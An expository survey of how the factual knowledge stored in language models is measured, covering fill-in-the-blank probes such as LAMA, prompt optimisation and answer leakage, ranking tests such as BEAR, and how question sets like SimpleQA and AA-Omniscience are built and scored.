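# Measuring how much factual knowledge language models store, and how the way of asking changes the result

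## What is being measured when a model's knowledge is tested

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to generate text by training on a very large body of text. It can often name the capital of a country or the author of a novel without searching the web or opening a document. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can state using only the numbers inside it. A closed-book question is one that the model must answer from parametric knowledge.

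To test a model's factual knowledge, testers choose the wording of the questions, the answer format, any worked examples, whether the model may write out its reasoning first, and how many answers it gives. These choices make up the elicitation method, and different methods can produce very different estimates of what the same model knows.

### How a model produces an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 44% after "So long and thanks for", "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. To generate text, the program picks one token, adds it to the end, computes new probabilities and picks again.

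The next token can be chosen in more than one way. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture slides call the local maximum. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

The probabilities come from a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers also loosely called weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training sets their values in two phases. During pretraining, the network is trained to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text (over 15 trillion tokens for that Llama model). The network stores facts in this phase because they improve its predictions. For example, it can better predict what follows "The author of 'A Room of One's Own'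 is" if its parameters somehow hold the name Virginia Woolf. Post-training then adjusts the same parameters further. It includes instruction tuning, which trains the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model.

Even a base model can answer questions, because an answer is a likely continuation of a question. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a good model assigns a high probability to "Charles" after the prompt "Q: Who wrote 'The Origin of Species'? A:", and then to "Darwin" after "Charles".

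A language model contains no list of facts that a tester could count, so the tester has to supply one. Many researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, the form used in databases of world knowledge. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) gives the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). A triple like this is easy to turn into a question or a sentence with a gap. Many facts don't fit this form well, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) instead uses whole statements from Wikipedia, whose relations can be more complicated.

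### One fact, four tests

Suppose a tester wants to find out whether a model knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra. She could use any of four common tests.

| Test | What the model receives | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | "The capital of Australia is" | The text continues with "Canberra" |
| Question | "What is the capital of Australia?" | The reply names Canberra |
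| Lettered choice | The question, the options A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra, D. Perth, then "Answer:" | "C" is the most probable letter |
| Ranking | The question four times, each time followed by one of the cities | "Canberra" gets the highest probability score |

The completion test is a fill-in-the-blank probe with the blank at the end. A model can fail it with a true and fluent completion, such as "The capital of Australia is a planned city", which doesn't name the capital. Calderon and colleagues encountered this ambiguity with post-trained models and added a direct question in the same context to avoid it.

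Asking the question directly avoids that problem but creates another, because a base model may treat the question as one line of a quiz and write another question, about New Zealand, instead of answering. A multiple-choice question requires less, since the right answer is already listed, but the model has to match the city to its letter, which is a separate skill from knowing geography.

Ranking needs no written answer at all. As *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) explains, the tester scores each option on its own, so the order of the options cannot matter. The score starts from the probability of the whole answer, which is a product over its tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

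P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × …

If a model's vocabulary splits "Canberra" into two tokens with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9, the name's probability is their product, 0.27. Canberra only has to score higher than the other three options, so a model can pass even if it would never generate the name without seeing the list. Multiplying probabilities also puts long answers at a disadvantage, because every extra token multiplies the total by a number below one. Testers therefore often take the logarithm and divide by the number of tokens. Some also correct for how probable an option is without the question, since "Sydney" appears often in text unrelated to capitals. The choice of correction can change whether a model passes.

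The answer format can make a large difference to scores. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same multiple-choice questions in two formats, without changing the models' weights. On MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, the models averaged 63.6% when they picked a letter and 40.1% when the researchers ranked the options by probability. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with ranking. Lee and colleagues point out that a question beginning "Which of the following" hardly makes sense without its options in view, whereas continuing a scene is close to what models learn to do in pretraining.

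### Why an answer can be wrong or missing

A plain accuracy score lumps together failures with quite different causes.

The simplest cause is that the model never learned the fact. The training text may not have contained it, or the model may have been too small to retain it.

Alternatively, the weights hold the fact in some form and the question does not bring it out. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that can answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fails when the question is who played their first gig there. A fact that the weights store in some form is an encoded fact, and a wrong answer about one is a recall failure. (Calderon and colleagues turn both ideas into formal definitions, which a later section takes up.)

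Many models now generate text, which researchers call thinking, before their final answer, and some recall failures are visible in that text. In a transcript in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), a model writes that Athens is the capital of Greece, goes back and forth for several lines, and then answers Thessaloniki. In *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a small reasoning model is asked which city the Sydney Opera House is in and answers Petersham. A grader would rightly mark both answers wrong, but it would be odd to conclude from them that the models had never learned these facts.

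A model may also decline to answer, because it lacks the knowledge or because post-training made it cautious. Its score then depends on how the tester counts refusals. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, it scores 60% when refusals count as errors and 86% when the tester leaves them out. Calderon and colleagues leave them out, using a grader with a separate label for answers that make no attempt or that it cannot verify.

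Finally, the grader, meaning the rule or second model that decides whether an answer counts as correct, can mark a correct answer wrong. In *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models* (2024), which includes the Canberra question, one model replied "The capital of Australia is Canberra". An automatic measure of agreement with the answer key gave this reply 0.004, while a GPT model acting as judge marked it as the same as the key. Simpler graders look for an exact match of characters, and Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) warn in *Inside-Out* that these misjudge paraphrases, such as "NYC" for "New York City". The key itself can also be wrong or out of date. Calderon and colleagues guarded against this by choosing facts that do not change over time and checking them by hand, which led them to discard just under 2%.

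### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have faced a version of this problem. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of it. Speech is full of false starts and errors, so it reflects a speaker's knowledge imperfectly. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" by a slip of the tongue still knows the past tense of "swim".

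Firestone (2020) uses the slip as an example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, where he argues that tests of machines need the same distinction. In one of his cases from psychology, babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed babies puppet shows instead, which require no hand control, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support. In another case, researchers thought that an unsuitable vocal tract might be hiding a chimpanzee's ability for language, so they taught the chimpanzee, Nim, sign language, but he still failed to acquire its grammar. That failure is much better evidence of a missing ability than the silence of a chimpanzee who has only heard English.

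In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that makes no reference to a mind. Performance can overstate competence, as when a student passes by cheating, or understate it, as when anxiety makes a capable student fail. They complain that people who study language models nearly always worry about overstating competence and forget that performance can also understate it.

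They have a point, but the distinction can be abused. Anyone determined to find knowledge in a model can blame each failure on the test conditions, and "ideal" conditions might include a prompt that gives the answer away. A reasonable approach, based on Nim's case, is to identify the obstacle, remove it without supplying the answer, and accept the result.

For language models, one obvious obstacle to remove is the need to talk about the answer. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares asking models questions about language with reading the relevant probabilities directly. To test grammar, for instance, one can ask which word should follow "The keys to the cabinet", or check whether the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". The direct readings were generally as good or better, and Hu and Levy conclude that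 failure under questioning is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. Their experiments covered word prediction, plausibility and grammar, so they support the same conclusion about facts only by analogy, but they do suggest looking for competence in the probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues look beyond the probabilities to the network's internal activity, and define knowledge as ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

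### What one answer is worth

A correct answer may be a guess. If a model has learned half of the facts on a four-option test and picks at random on the rest, on average it will score 62.5% and one in five of its correct answers will be luck. Open questions leave less room for chance, but a model can still do well by naming the most likely-sounding candidate. Gekhman and colleagues therefore restricted their test to relations that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a book's author.

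Even when a model's correct answer is not a guess, the model may know very little about the subject. A sample in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) shows a small model correctly naming Canberra as Australia's capital, then describing it as the country's largest city, on the northern coast, with more than three million people. Canberra is a much smaller city, inland in the south-east. A test that asked only for the capital would still mark the answer correct.

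A single wrong answer is also weak evidence of what a model knows, partly because of how the program picks its tokens. Suppose a model begins its reply to the Canberra question with "Sydney" 30% of the time, "Canberra" 25%, "It" 25% and "The" 20%, and that "It" and "The" always lead to "It is Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra". Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, will produce Sydney on every run, although 70% of sampled answers would be correct. These numbers are invented, but Gekhman and colleagues describe the same problem, in which greedy decoding can yield a wrong answer even when the model gives correct ones a higher probability.

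Asking about each fact several times and in several ways helps with both kinds of error, but it does not settle how many of those attempts must succeed before the model counts as knowing the fact. Safavi and Koutra (2021) reviewed the early research in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* and found that studies set their own standards for what a model should know, and so came to different conclusions.

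### Who needs the answer

Developers need to know why their models fail, because the remedies differ. According to Calderon and colleagues, facts that a model never encoded call for changes to pretraining, such as a larger model or broader data, while recall failures call for better post-training. A developer who mistakes a recall failure for a missing fact may spend heavily on training the model on facts it has already encoded.

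A model that fails a set of questions on a hazardous subject may still hold the knowledge. An evaluator who has tried only one question format, with one answer per question, cannot rule that out. Gekhman and colleagues warn that knowledge a model holds but does not express could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information.

A report on a model's knowledge should at least state how the tester asked the questions. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, calls a score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, "generally uninterpretable" when it is reported without further detail. On that test, the models in Lee and colleagues' study averaged 77.8% when they picked letters and 41.5% when the researchers ranked the options.

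## Fill-in-the-blank probes

Much of the early research on how many facts language models hold grew out of LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), a test that Petroni and colleagues published in 2019. It consists of fill-in-the-blank probes, statements with one part removed that a model has to complete. The scores are outdated because the models were tiny by present standards, but the arguments about what the scores meant still apply to any test of parametric knowledge.

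Google's BERT did best. Its larger version, BERT-large, has 340 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. BERT is a masked language model. The training program hides tokens at random places in a text, and the network learns to predict each one from the words on both sides, instead of learning to predict the next token. A statement with a blank looks just like BERT's training material, so researchers could test the model without further training.

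### How LAMA works

The facts come from four sources. The last column gives BERT-large's score on each.

| Source | Kind of fact | Number of facts | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places of birth and death and dates of birth, from Wikipedia | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | 41 relations from the database Wikidata, such as capitals, employers and native languages | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as that ravens can fly | 11,458 | 19.2% |
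| SQuAD | Quiz questions about Wikipedia articles | 305 | 17.4% |

For each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template, such as "X was born in Y", then replaced X with the subject of each fact and Y with a blank. For ConceptNet, they blanked out a word in an existing sentence. They reworded the SQuAD questions by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [blank]".

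The right answer always had to be a single token. Generating longer answers requires extra settings, such as a length correction, and the researchers worried that these would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. They also made every model choose from the same list, the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the models' vocabularies shared, because a longer list makes it harder for the right token to rank first.

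The model gives each token on the list a probability of filling the blank, and the program ranks the tokens by that probability. If the right token comes first, the fact counts as known. The score, precision at one, is the share of known facts in each relation, averaged over the relations. Where the data list several right answers for a subject, the program removes all but the one being tested before ranking.

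*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* reported that BERT-large's results varied widely by relation. The model scored 74.5% on the two T-REx relations that link countries or regions to their capitals, but only 1.4% on dates of birth. On T-REx as a whole, it came close to the 33.8% scored by a system built to extract facts from text, even though that system had sentences stating the facts. This result made it reasonable to ask whether language models could serve as knowledge bases. But a program that always gave each relation's most common answer would have scored 22.0%.

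Some of BERT-large's wrong answers differed from the answer key only in number or spelling. Its top prediction for "English bulldog is a subclass of" was "dogs" instead of "dog", and for the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes it gave "Labour" instead of "Labor". The correct token was among its top ten predictions for around 60% of the T-REx facts.

### The search for better prompts

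Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew, because a wrong answer could result from the wording of the template. When they tried other templates for some relations, some worked better and some worse. They compared their test to a traditional database, which accepts only one name for each relation. A user who asks for "is-working-for" when the database has "works-for" gets nothing, even though the database contains the fact.

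If the score is a lower bound, better prompts should raise it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the template. They therefore collected Wikipedia sentences that mention both the subject and object of a known fact, and turned the words connecting the two into new prompts. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. They chose among the candidates by measuring how well each prompt worked on a separate set of facts about the same relation.

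The best single prompts raised the T-REx score from 31.1% to 34.1% for BERT-base, the smaller version, and from 32.3% to 39.4% for BERT-large. Changing one word, from "X plays in Y position" to "X plays at Y position", added 23.2 points on that relation. A weighted combination of prompts brought BERT-base to 39.6%, and the model got 52.6% of the facts right with at least one of the prompts.

These prompts were still more or less English, but *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) dropped that requirement. Its program places five or seven filler tokens between the subject and the blank, then improves them one at a time. At each step it calculates which replacement tokens should most increase the probability of the right answers on a batch of training facts, tries the most promising ones and keeps the best. For the position a player plays, it produced "ediatric striker ice baseman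 defensive". BERT-base scored 43.3% with such prompts, and Shin and colleagues concluded that the model contained more facts than earlier estimates suggested.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further and gave up tokens altogether. Before a network processes a token, it converts it into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base). Zhong and colleagues adjusted the numbers in the prompt directly, leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. For each relation they used 800 training facts and searched for the vectors that minimised

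loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(right answer | subject, prompt vectors),

where n is the number of training facts and the sum runs over them. A prompt that gives the right answers higher probabilities has a lower loss. This method took BERT-base to 48.6%, more than half as much again as the hand-written templates.

### Prompts that learn the answers

The lower-bound argument assumes that every right answer comes from the model rather than the prompt. A hand-written template contains no information about the answers, but a prompt tuned on hundreds of facts might. None of the training facts appears in the test, but they can still help with test questions because some answers are much more common than others. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the questions about continents, and French to 60% of those about native languages.

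Zhong and colleagues tested this by tuning vectors for a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which cannot hold any facts. The tuned prompts still got 19.9% of the answers right, compared with 50.8% with the real BERT-base on the same reduced set of questions. Nearly all the correct answers came from prompts that made the network give a relation's most common answer. AutoPrompt's search found no useful prompts for the random network, but the prompts it found for the real BERT also favoured common answers. Its prompt for the position a person held, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", produced "bishop" for every subject in the test. Shin and colleagues had acknowledged that their prompts often just made the majority answer more likely.

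BERT may well store some of the facts that can also be guessed using a prompt, so it would be wrong to simply subtract 19.9 from 50.8. Zhong and colleagues instead divided the test facts into easy and hard. A fact was easy if at least one of three simple predictors, trained on the same training facts, got it right. One predictor only counted which words in a subject's name went with which answers, and the other two were BERT networks with some or all of their parameters randomised before training. The remaining facts, about two-thirds of the total, were hard. BERT-base scored as follows.

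| Prompt | All facts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Mined or paraphrased prompt | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Learned vectors | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

(The AutoPrompt figure is slightly lower than the original one because Zhong and colleagues ran the published five-token prompts themselves.)

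AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points over the hand-written templates on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so most of its apparent success at finding knowledge was probably guessing. The learned vectors gained 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that the templates had missed some of the models' knowledge. Zhong and colleagues caution, however, that some hard facts may also be predictable from the training facts in ways their three predictors did not detect. On capitals, where guessing the most common answer doesn't help, the hand-written templates beat all the optimised prompts. Two years later, the survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) still described it as unclear whether gains from optimised prompts came from knowledge leaking in through the prompt.

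### Guessing with an ordinary template

Hand-written templates avoid this leak, but a model can still guess. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. They suspected that BERT inferred the language from the name in both cases.

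The questions went through two filters. The first deleted every fact whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Apple Watch. The second applied to questions about people. For example, it deleted the question about Jean Marais's language if BERT, when prompted for the language in which "Jean" is a common name, gave French among its top three answers. On Google-RE and T-REx combined, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6% to 24.6% after the first filter and to 23.0% after the second.

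The subjects' names seem to have made the deleted questions easy. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which a vector learned from Wikipedia replaced each subject's name, so the spelling was not part of the input. Deleting the questions lowered that version's score only from 28.5% to 27.8%. If the questions had been easier for other reasons, its score would probably have fallen further.

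A template can also push a model towards the same few answers whatever the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, built a new set of facts for LAMA's 41 relations in which each possible answer to a relation is correct equally often. BERT-large's score dropped from 30.4% to 16.5%. Its five most frequent answers for each relation still made up 52% of its predictions on average, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. When the researchers also hid the subject, leaving only "[blank] was born in [blank]", the model's predictions for the second blank resembled its usual ones in most relations. Part of the drop may be because the balanced set includes more rare answers.

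Cao and colleagues then argued that the "better" prompts of earlier studies scored higher only because they fitted LAMA's answers more closely. In one of their examples, the template "X was born in Y" scored 40.3% on questions about where people worked, while "X used to work in Y" scored 11.0%, which is hard to explain otherwise.

Another of their examples, citizenship, is less convincing. "X returned to Y" scored 43.6% and LAMA's template scored zero, but that template was "X is Y citizen", which fits an adjective such as "Danish", while the answer key contains names of countries. Zhong and colleagues found that the sensible prompt "X is a citizen of Y" raised BERT-base from zero to 41.5% on the same relation. Here the original score was too low, and a better prompt at least partly corrected it.

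### Negation, distraction and paraphrase

Even when a correct answer is not a guess, it may come from a loose association between words. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, added "not" to LAMA's statements and compared the answers. BERT-large completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly". On the T-REx relations in which many subjects can share one answer, adding "not" left the model's top answer unchanged for 45% of the statements.

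BERT's answers to negated statements are good evidence that it handled negation badly, but weaker evidence about which facts it stored. A statement such as "Platonism is not named after [blank]" has many true completions but no obvious one, and the test does not let a model decline to answer. To answer "Plato", BERT must still have learned some connection between Plato and Platonism, if only from the spelling. The experiment does undermine the idea that filling in a blank correctly amounts to holding the statement true.

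In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of statements that BERT-large had completed correctly. In the same group of T-REx relations, adding a random word, as in "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in [blank]", made 22% of the correct answers wrong. Adding a wrong answer that BERT had ranked highly, such as "Prussia?", made 60% wrong. Since the model had first completed all these statements correctly, the new errors were failures to recall the facts, or signs that the first answers had been uncertain guesses.

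Rewording a statement without changing its meaning is a fairer test. For *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues compiled ParaRel, a set of 328 phrasings, which language experts had checked, for 38 relations. To make the task easier, they restricted each model to answers that occur for the relation, such as cities for a birthplace. BERT-large correctly answered Amsterdam for the Dutch statesman Adriaan Pauw when the template was "X was born in Y", but answered Madagascar when it was "X is native to Y".

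Over the 31 relations with a single right answer per subject, two phrasings of the same fact got the same answer from BERT-large 61.1% of the time. The effect on its measured knowledge was large:

| What counts as knowing a fact | BERT-large |
|---|---|
| Right under every phrasing | 29.5% |
| Right under LAMA's original phrasing | 48.1% |
| Right under at least one phrasing | 65.7% |

Guessing can inflate the scores at both extremes, so neither is a safe estimate. Some of the successes in the bottom row must be luck, because each relation has nearly nine phrasings on average and a short list of answers. The top row is stricter, but a model that always gave the most common answer would still be perfectly consistent and score 23.1%.

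Some of the inconsistency arose because models failed to recall facts they had stored. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give matching answers to different phrasings, using facts from only three relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every phrasing rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The training is unlikely to have taught it these additional facts, since it covered relations such as the original language of a film and the test covered others, such as who owns which company. *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models* (2022) translated ParaRel into 45 other languages and found considerably lower consistency in them than in English. These results are for early models. A test of recent models, described in a later section, found no effect of phrasing.

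### When a score is too low and when it is too high

A fill-in-the-blank score is too low when the template is clumsy or calls for the wrong kind of word, when the answer key includes "dog" but not "dogs", or when the model has stored the fact but another word in the prompt leads it to a different answer. The score is too high when a few answers account for most of a relation's facts, when the subject's name reveals the answer, or when someone has tuned the prompt on similar facts. Several of these problems can affect the same test, so the true figure for BERT-large could be above or below LAMA's 32.3%, which is a lower bound only in the loose sense that better wording might have found more facts.

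Trying several natural phrasings reduces the risk of missing a fact that the model stores. Guessing can also raise the score, so a higher score doesn't prove that the measurement has improved. To limit guessing, a tester can balance the answers, remove names that give away the answer, and run the same prompts on a network that stores no facts.

### Ranking whole statements

LAMA suited BERT much better than it suits today's models, most of which predict from left to right. Given "Patrick Oboya plays in [blank] position", such a model has to fill the blank before it reaches the word "position". One solution is to keep only the prompts that end with the blank, as *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) did. This kept LAMA's facts in use for some years. *Unnatural language processing* (2023), for instance, used them to study how two left-to-right models, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, respond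 to machine-generated prompts.

The single-token rule caused more difficulty. Models split words into tokens differently, and one version of BERT splits even "Togo" into two. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024) calculated in *BEAR* that RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, splits 88% of the names of UN member countries. They also calculated that testing RoBERTa's base version on LAMA would mean discarding 63% of the facts in an average relation. A comparison of several models can use only the answers that all of them treat as one token.

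BEAR avoids both problems by removing the blank. It applies the ranking test described earlier to whole statements, one for each possible answer. With a left-to-right model, a statement's score is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. In an example from Wiland and colleagues, "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" scores −6.2, against −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. The true statement scores highest, so the fact counts as known. Answers can be any length, and they can appear anywhere in the sentence because the words after the answer also contribute to the score.

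A masked model such as BERT has no direct equivalent of this sum, so the program hides the tokens of the statement one at a time and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities the model gives them. When it hides a token, it also hides any later tokens of the same word. Otherwise the model could guess the beginning of a long name from its end, and long names would score too high. The same test therefore works on both kinds of model, and Wiland and colleagues applied it to 22 models.

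They also chose the facts to avoid LAMA's faults. Within each relation, every answer is correct about equally often, and each question has only one correct answer. They left out relations that change quickly, such as where a person lives, and subjects whose names reveal the answer. They favoured subjects with Wikipedia pages in several languages, because other texts are more likely to mention these subjects. The standard version has 7,731 facts, and a larger one has 40,916.

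BEAR's answers are balanced, so a model gains little by always preferring a common name. As in any ranking test, though, a model can pass without being able to produce the answer, so a BEAR score is not comparable with a LAMA score.

Ranking and completion are both still used, mostly outside the original tests. In 2026, Lee and colleagues used ranking as one of the two formats in their multiple-choice comparison. That same year, Calderon and colleagues used completion to test whether a model has encoded a fact at all, with a passage from the source text instead of a short template.

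## Choosing the questions and scoring the answers

### What a score is a fraction of

LAMA and BEAR reported the share of facts a model got right across a few dozen database relations. Most newer tests ask direct questions instead and report the share the model answers correctly. How far that score applies to other facts depends on how the questions were chosen.

Nobody has a list of all facts from which to draw questions at random. Every set favours some facts over others, and the expected score is a weighted average:

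expected score = Σ w(f) × k(f)

The sum runs over all the facts that could have become questions. The weight w(f) is the chance that a question in the set is about fact f, and k(f) is 1 if the model answers that question correctly and 0 otherwise. A model that knows every capital city but no founding dates of towns will score 90% on a set with nine questions about capitals for every one about founding dates, and 10% if the proportions are reversed.

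Real rankings also depend on the mix of questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models in six professional and academic domains and scored them on accuracy, with a penalty for wrong answers. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. A set with more health questions and fewer legal ones could have had a different overall winner.

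### Where the questions come from

The older sets took questions that people had already written for other purposes. TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) collected them from quiz enthusiasts, and Natural Questions (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019) from queries that people had typed into Google. Both came with documents for finding the answers, but researchers testing parametric knowledge withhold those documents from the model. The Google queries may be closer to what people ask a chatbot, because they reflect what people want to look up rather than what quiz writers find interesting.

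PopQA (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) starts from a database. Its authors turned Wikidata triples into questions with templates and recorded how many people view each subject's Wikipedia page. A tester can therefore report separate scores for famous and obscure subjects. (Models do better on the famous ones, as a later section describes.)

OpenAI paid people to write new questions for SimpleQA. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes these as short questions that each have a single indisputable answer, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), a group at Google, later corrected and shortened the set in *SimpleQA Verified*, aiming for fewer mistakes and less repetition.

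AA-Omniscience comes from Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently. The questions cover 42 topics in fields where people use language models at work. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed the unsuitable ones. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit models related to GPT-5, and that many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

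| Test | Origin of the questions | Number | Selected for difficulty to models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | About 95,000 | No |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | Over 300,000 | No |
| PopQA | Wikidata triples | About 14,000 | No |
| SimpleQA | Paid question writers | 4,326 | Yes |
| SimpleQA Verified | SimpleQA | 1,000 | Yes, a second time |
| AA-Omniscience | GPT-5, from professional and academic sources | 6,000 (3,000 since October 2026) | Yes |

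### Questions kept because models failed them

Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models. A test can't be used to distinguish models that all score close to the maximum. The people writing questions for SimpleQA therefore saw how four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, answered each draft question, and had to discard the question unless at least one answer was wrong.

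Keeping only the questions that an earlier model missed makes the ranking more useful, but the score no longer shows what share of the facts a model knows. Suppose an old model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a tester keeps only the 300 it missed. The old model will score about zero on the new set, although it knows 70% of the original answers. A newer model that knows the same 700 answers and 100 more will score 33%. A third model that knows only 500 of the 1,000 answers, but 150 of the 300 that the tester kept, will score 50%, which is higher than the newer model's score even though the newer model knows 800 answers.

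SimpleQA used a milder rule, keeping a question if at least one of four responses was wrong. If each response had an independent 80% chance of being right, the question would still be kept 59% of the time. The set therefore contains an unknown mix of facts that the GPT-4 models lacked and facts that they usually got right. Converting a score on this set into a share of the original pool would also require the discarded questions, and even that pool would only represent what the writers thought to ask.

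The construction of SimpleQA Verified shows this effect. When Haas and colleagues had to choose among questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Finally, they discarded 73 of the remaining 1,073 questions because leading models could all answer them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, about what we would expect if it had answered nearly all of those 73 correctly.

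Selection can also favour one company's models over another's. GPT-4o, which helped select the questions for SimpleQA Verified, scored 3.5 points lower on it than on SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to another of the selecting models, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 2.9 higher. The selection may explain the drops, although the new set also has a different mix of topics. Wei and colleagues had the same worry about SimpleQA, so they tested Claude models, which didn't score highly either.

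Artificial Analysis continues to change which questions AA-Omniscience includes. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, replaced questions that had become too easy and corrected ambiguous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The same models scored 2 points lower on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. Scores from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and neither version estimates how much of law or medicine a model knows.

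*FACTS Parametric* tries to combine the two approaches. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), the questions reflect the interests of many users, but the developers then kept only those that were challenging for models. This filtering makes the set less representative of what people ask.

### What makes a question usable

Each question needs exactly one right answer. Wei and colleagues give the example of asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, which is a bad question because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. Question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. The system behind AA-Omniscience similarly narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

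The answer should also stay the same over time. SimpleQA's writers could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, but they could ask who her partner is in season 13. They also had to choose facts that were public by the end of 2023, so that models trained on text up to that date would not be at a disadvantage. Artificial Analysis accepted some disadvantage for older models to include more recent questions, but fewer than 2% of the questions in its original set had answers that first became available in 2025.

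The answer to a good question is hard to guess. A full date of birth is much harder to guess than a native language, which is one of the facts LAMA tests. SimpleQA's questions seem to meet this standard. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, attempted 99% of them and got 8.6% right. Some of those correct answers presumably came from stored knowledge, so its rate of lucky guesses was probably lower than that.

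Near-duplicate questions add little to a test and give too much weight to one narrow topic. SimpleQA, for example, has 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues found such groups by comparing the meaning and wording of questions, then kept only some questions from each group.

Finally, the answer key has to be correct. After finishing SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of its questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Of these, 15 were actually correct, 13 were the third person's mistakes, and 28 resulted from faults in the question or the key, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about 3%. In one case, two reputable websites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve. In another, a Rolls-Royce that had belonged to John Lennon was shown at the same exhibition in two different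 years.

Selecting for difficulty makes this problem worse, because a model that knows the true answer will be marked wrong on a question whose key is wrong. If 3% of the keys in a pool are wrong and a model gives the true answer to 70% of all questions, about 9% of the keys will be wrong among the questions the model appears to fail. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or because sources disagreed. Their standard differed from Wei and colleagues', so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but one would expect a higher rate among questions chosen for being hard.

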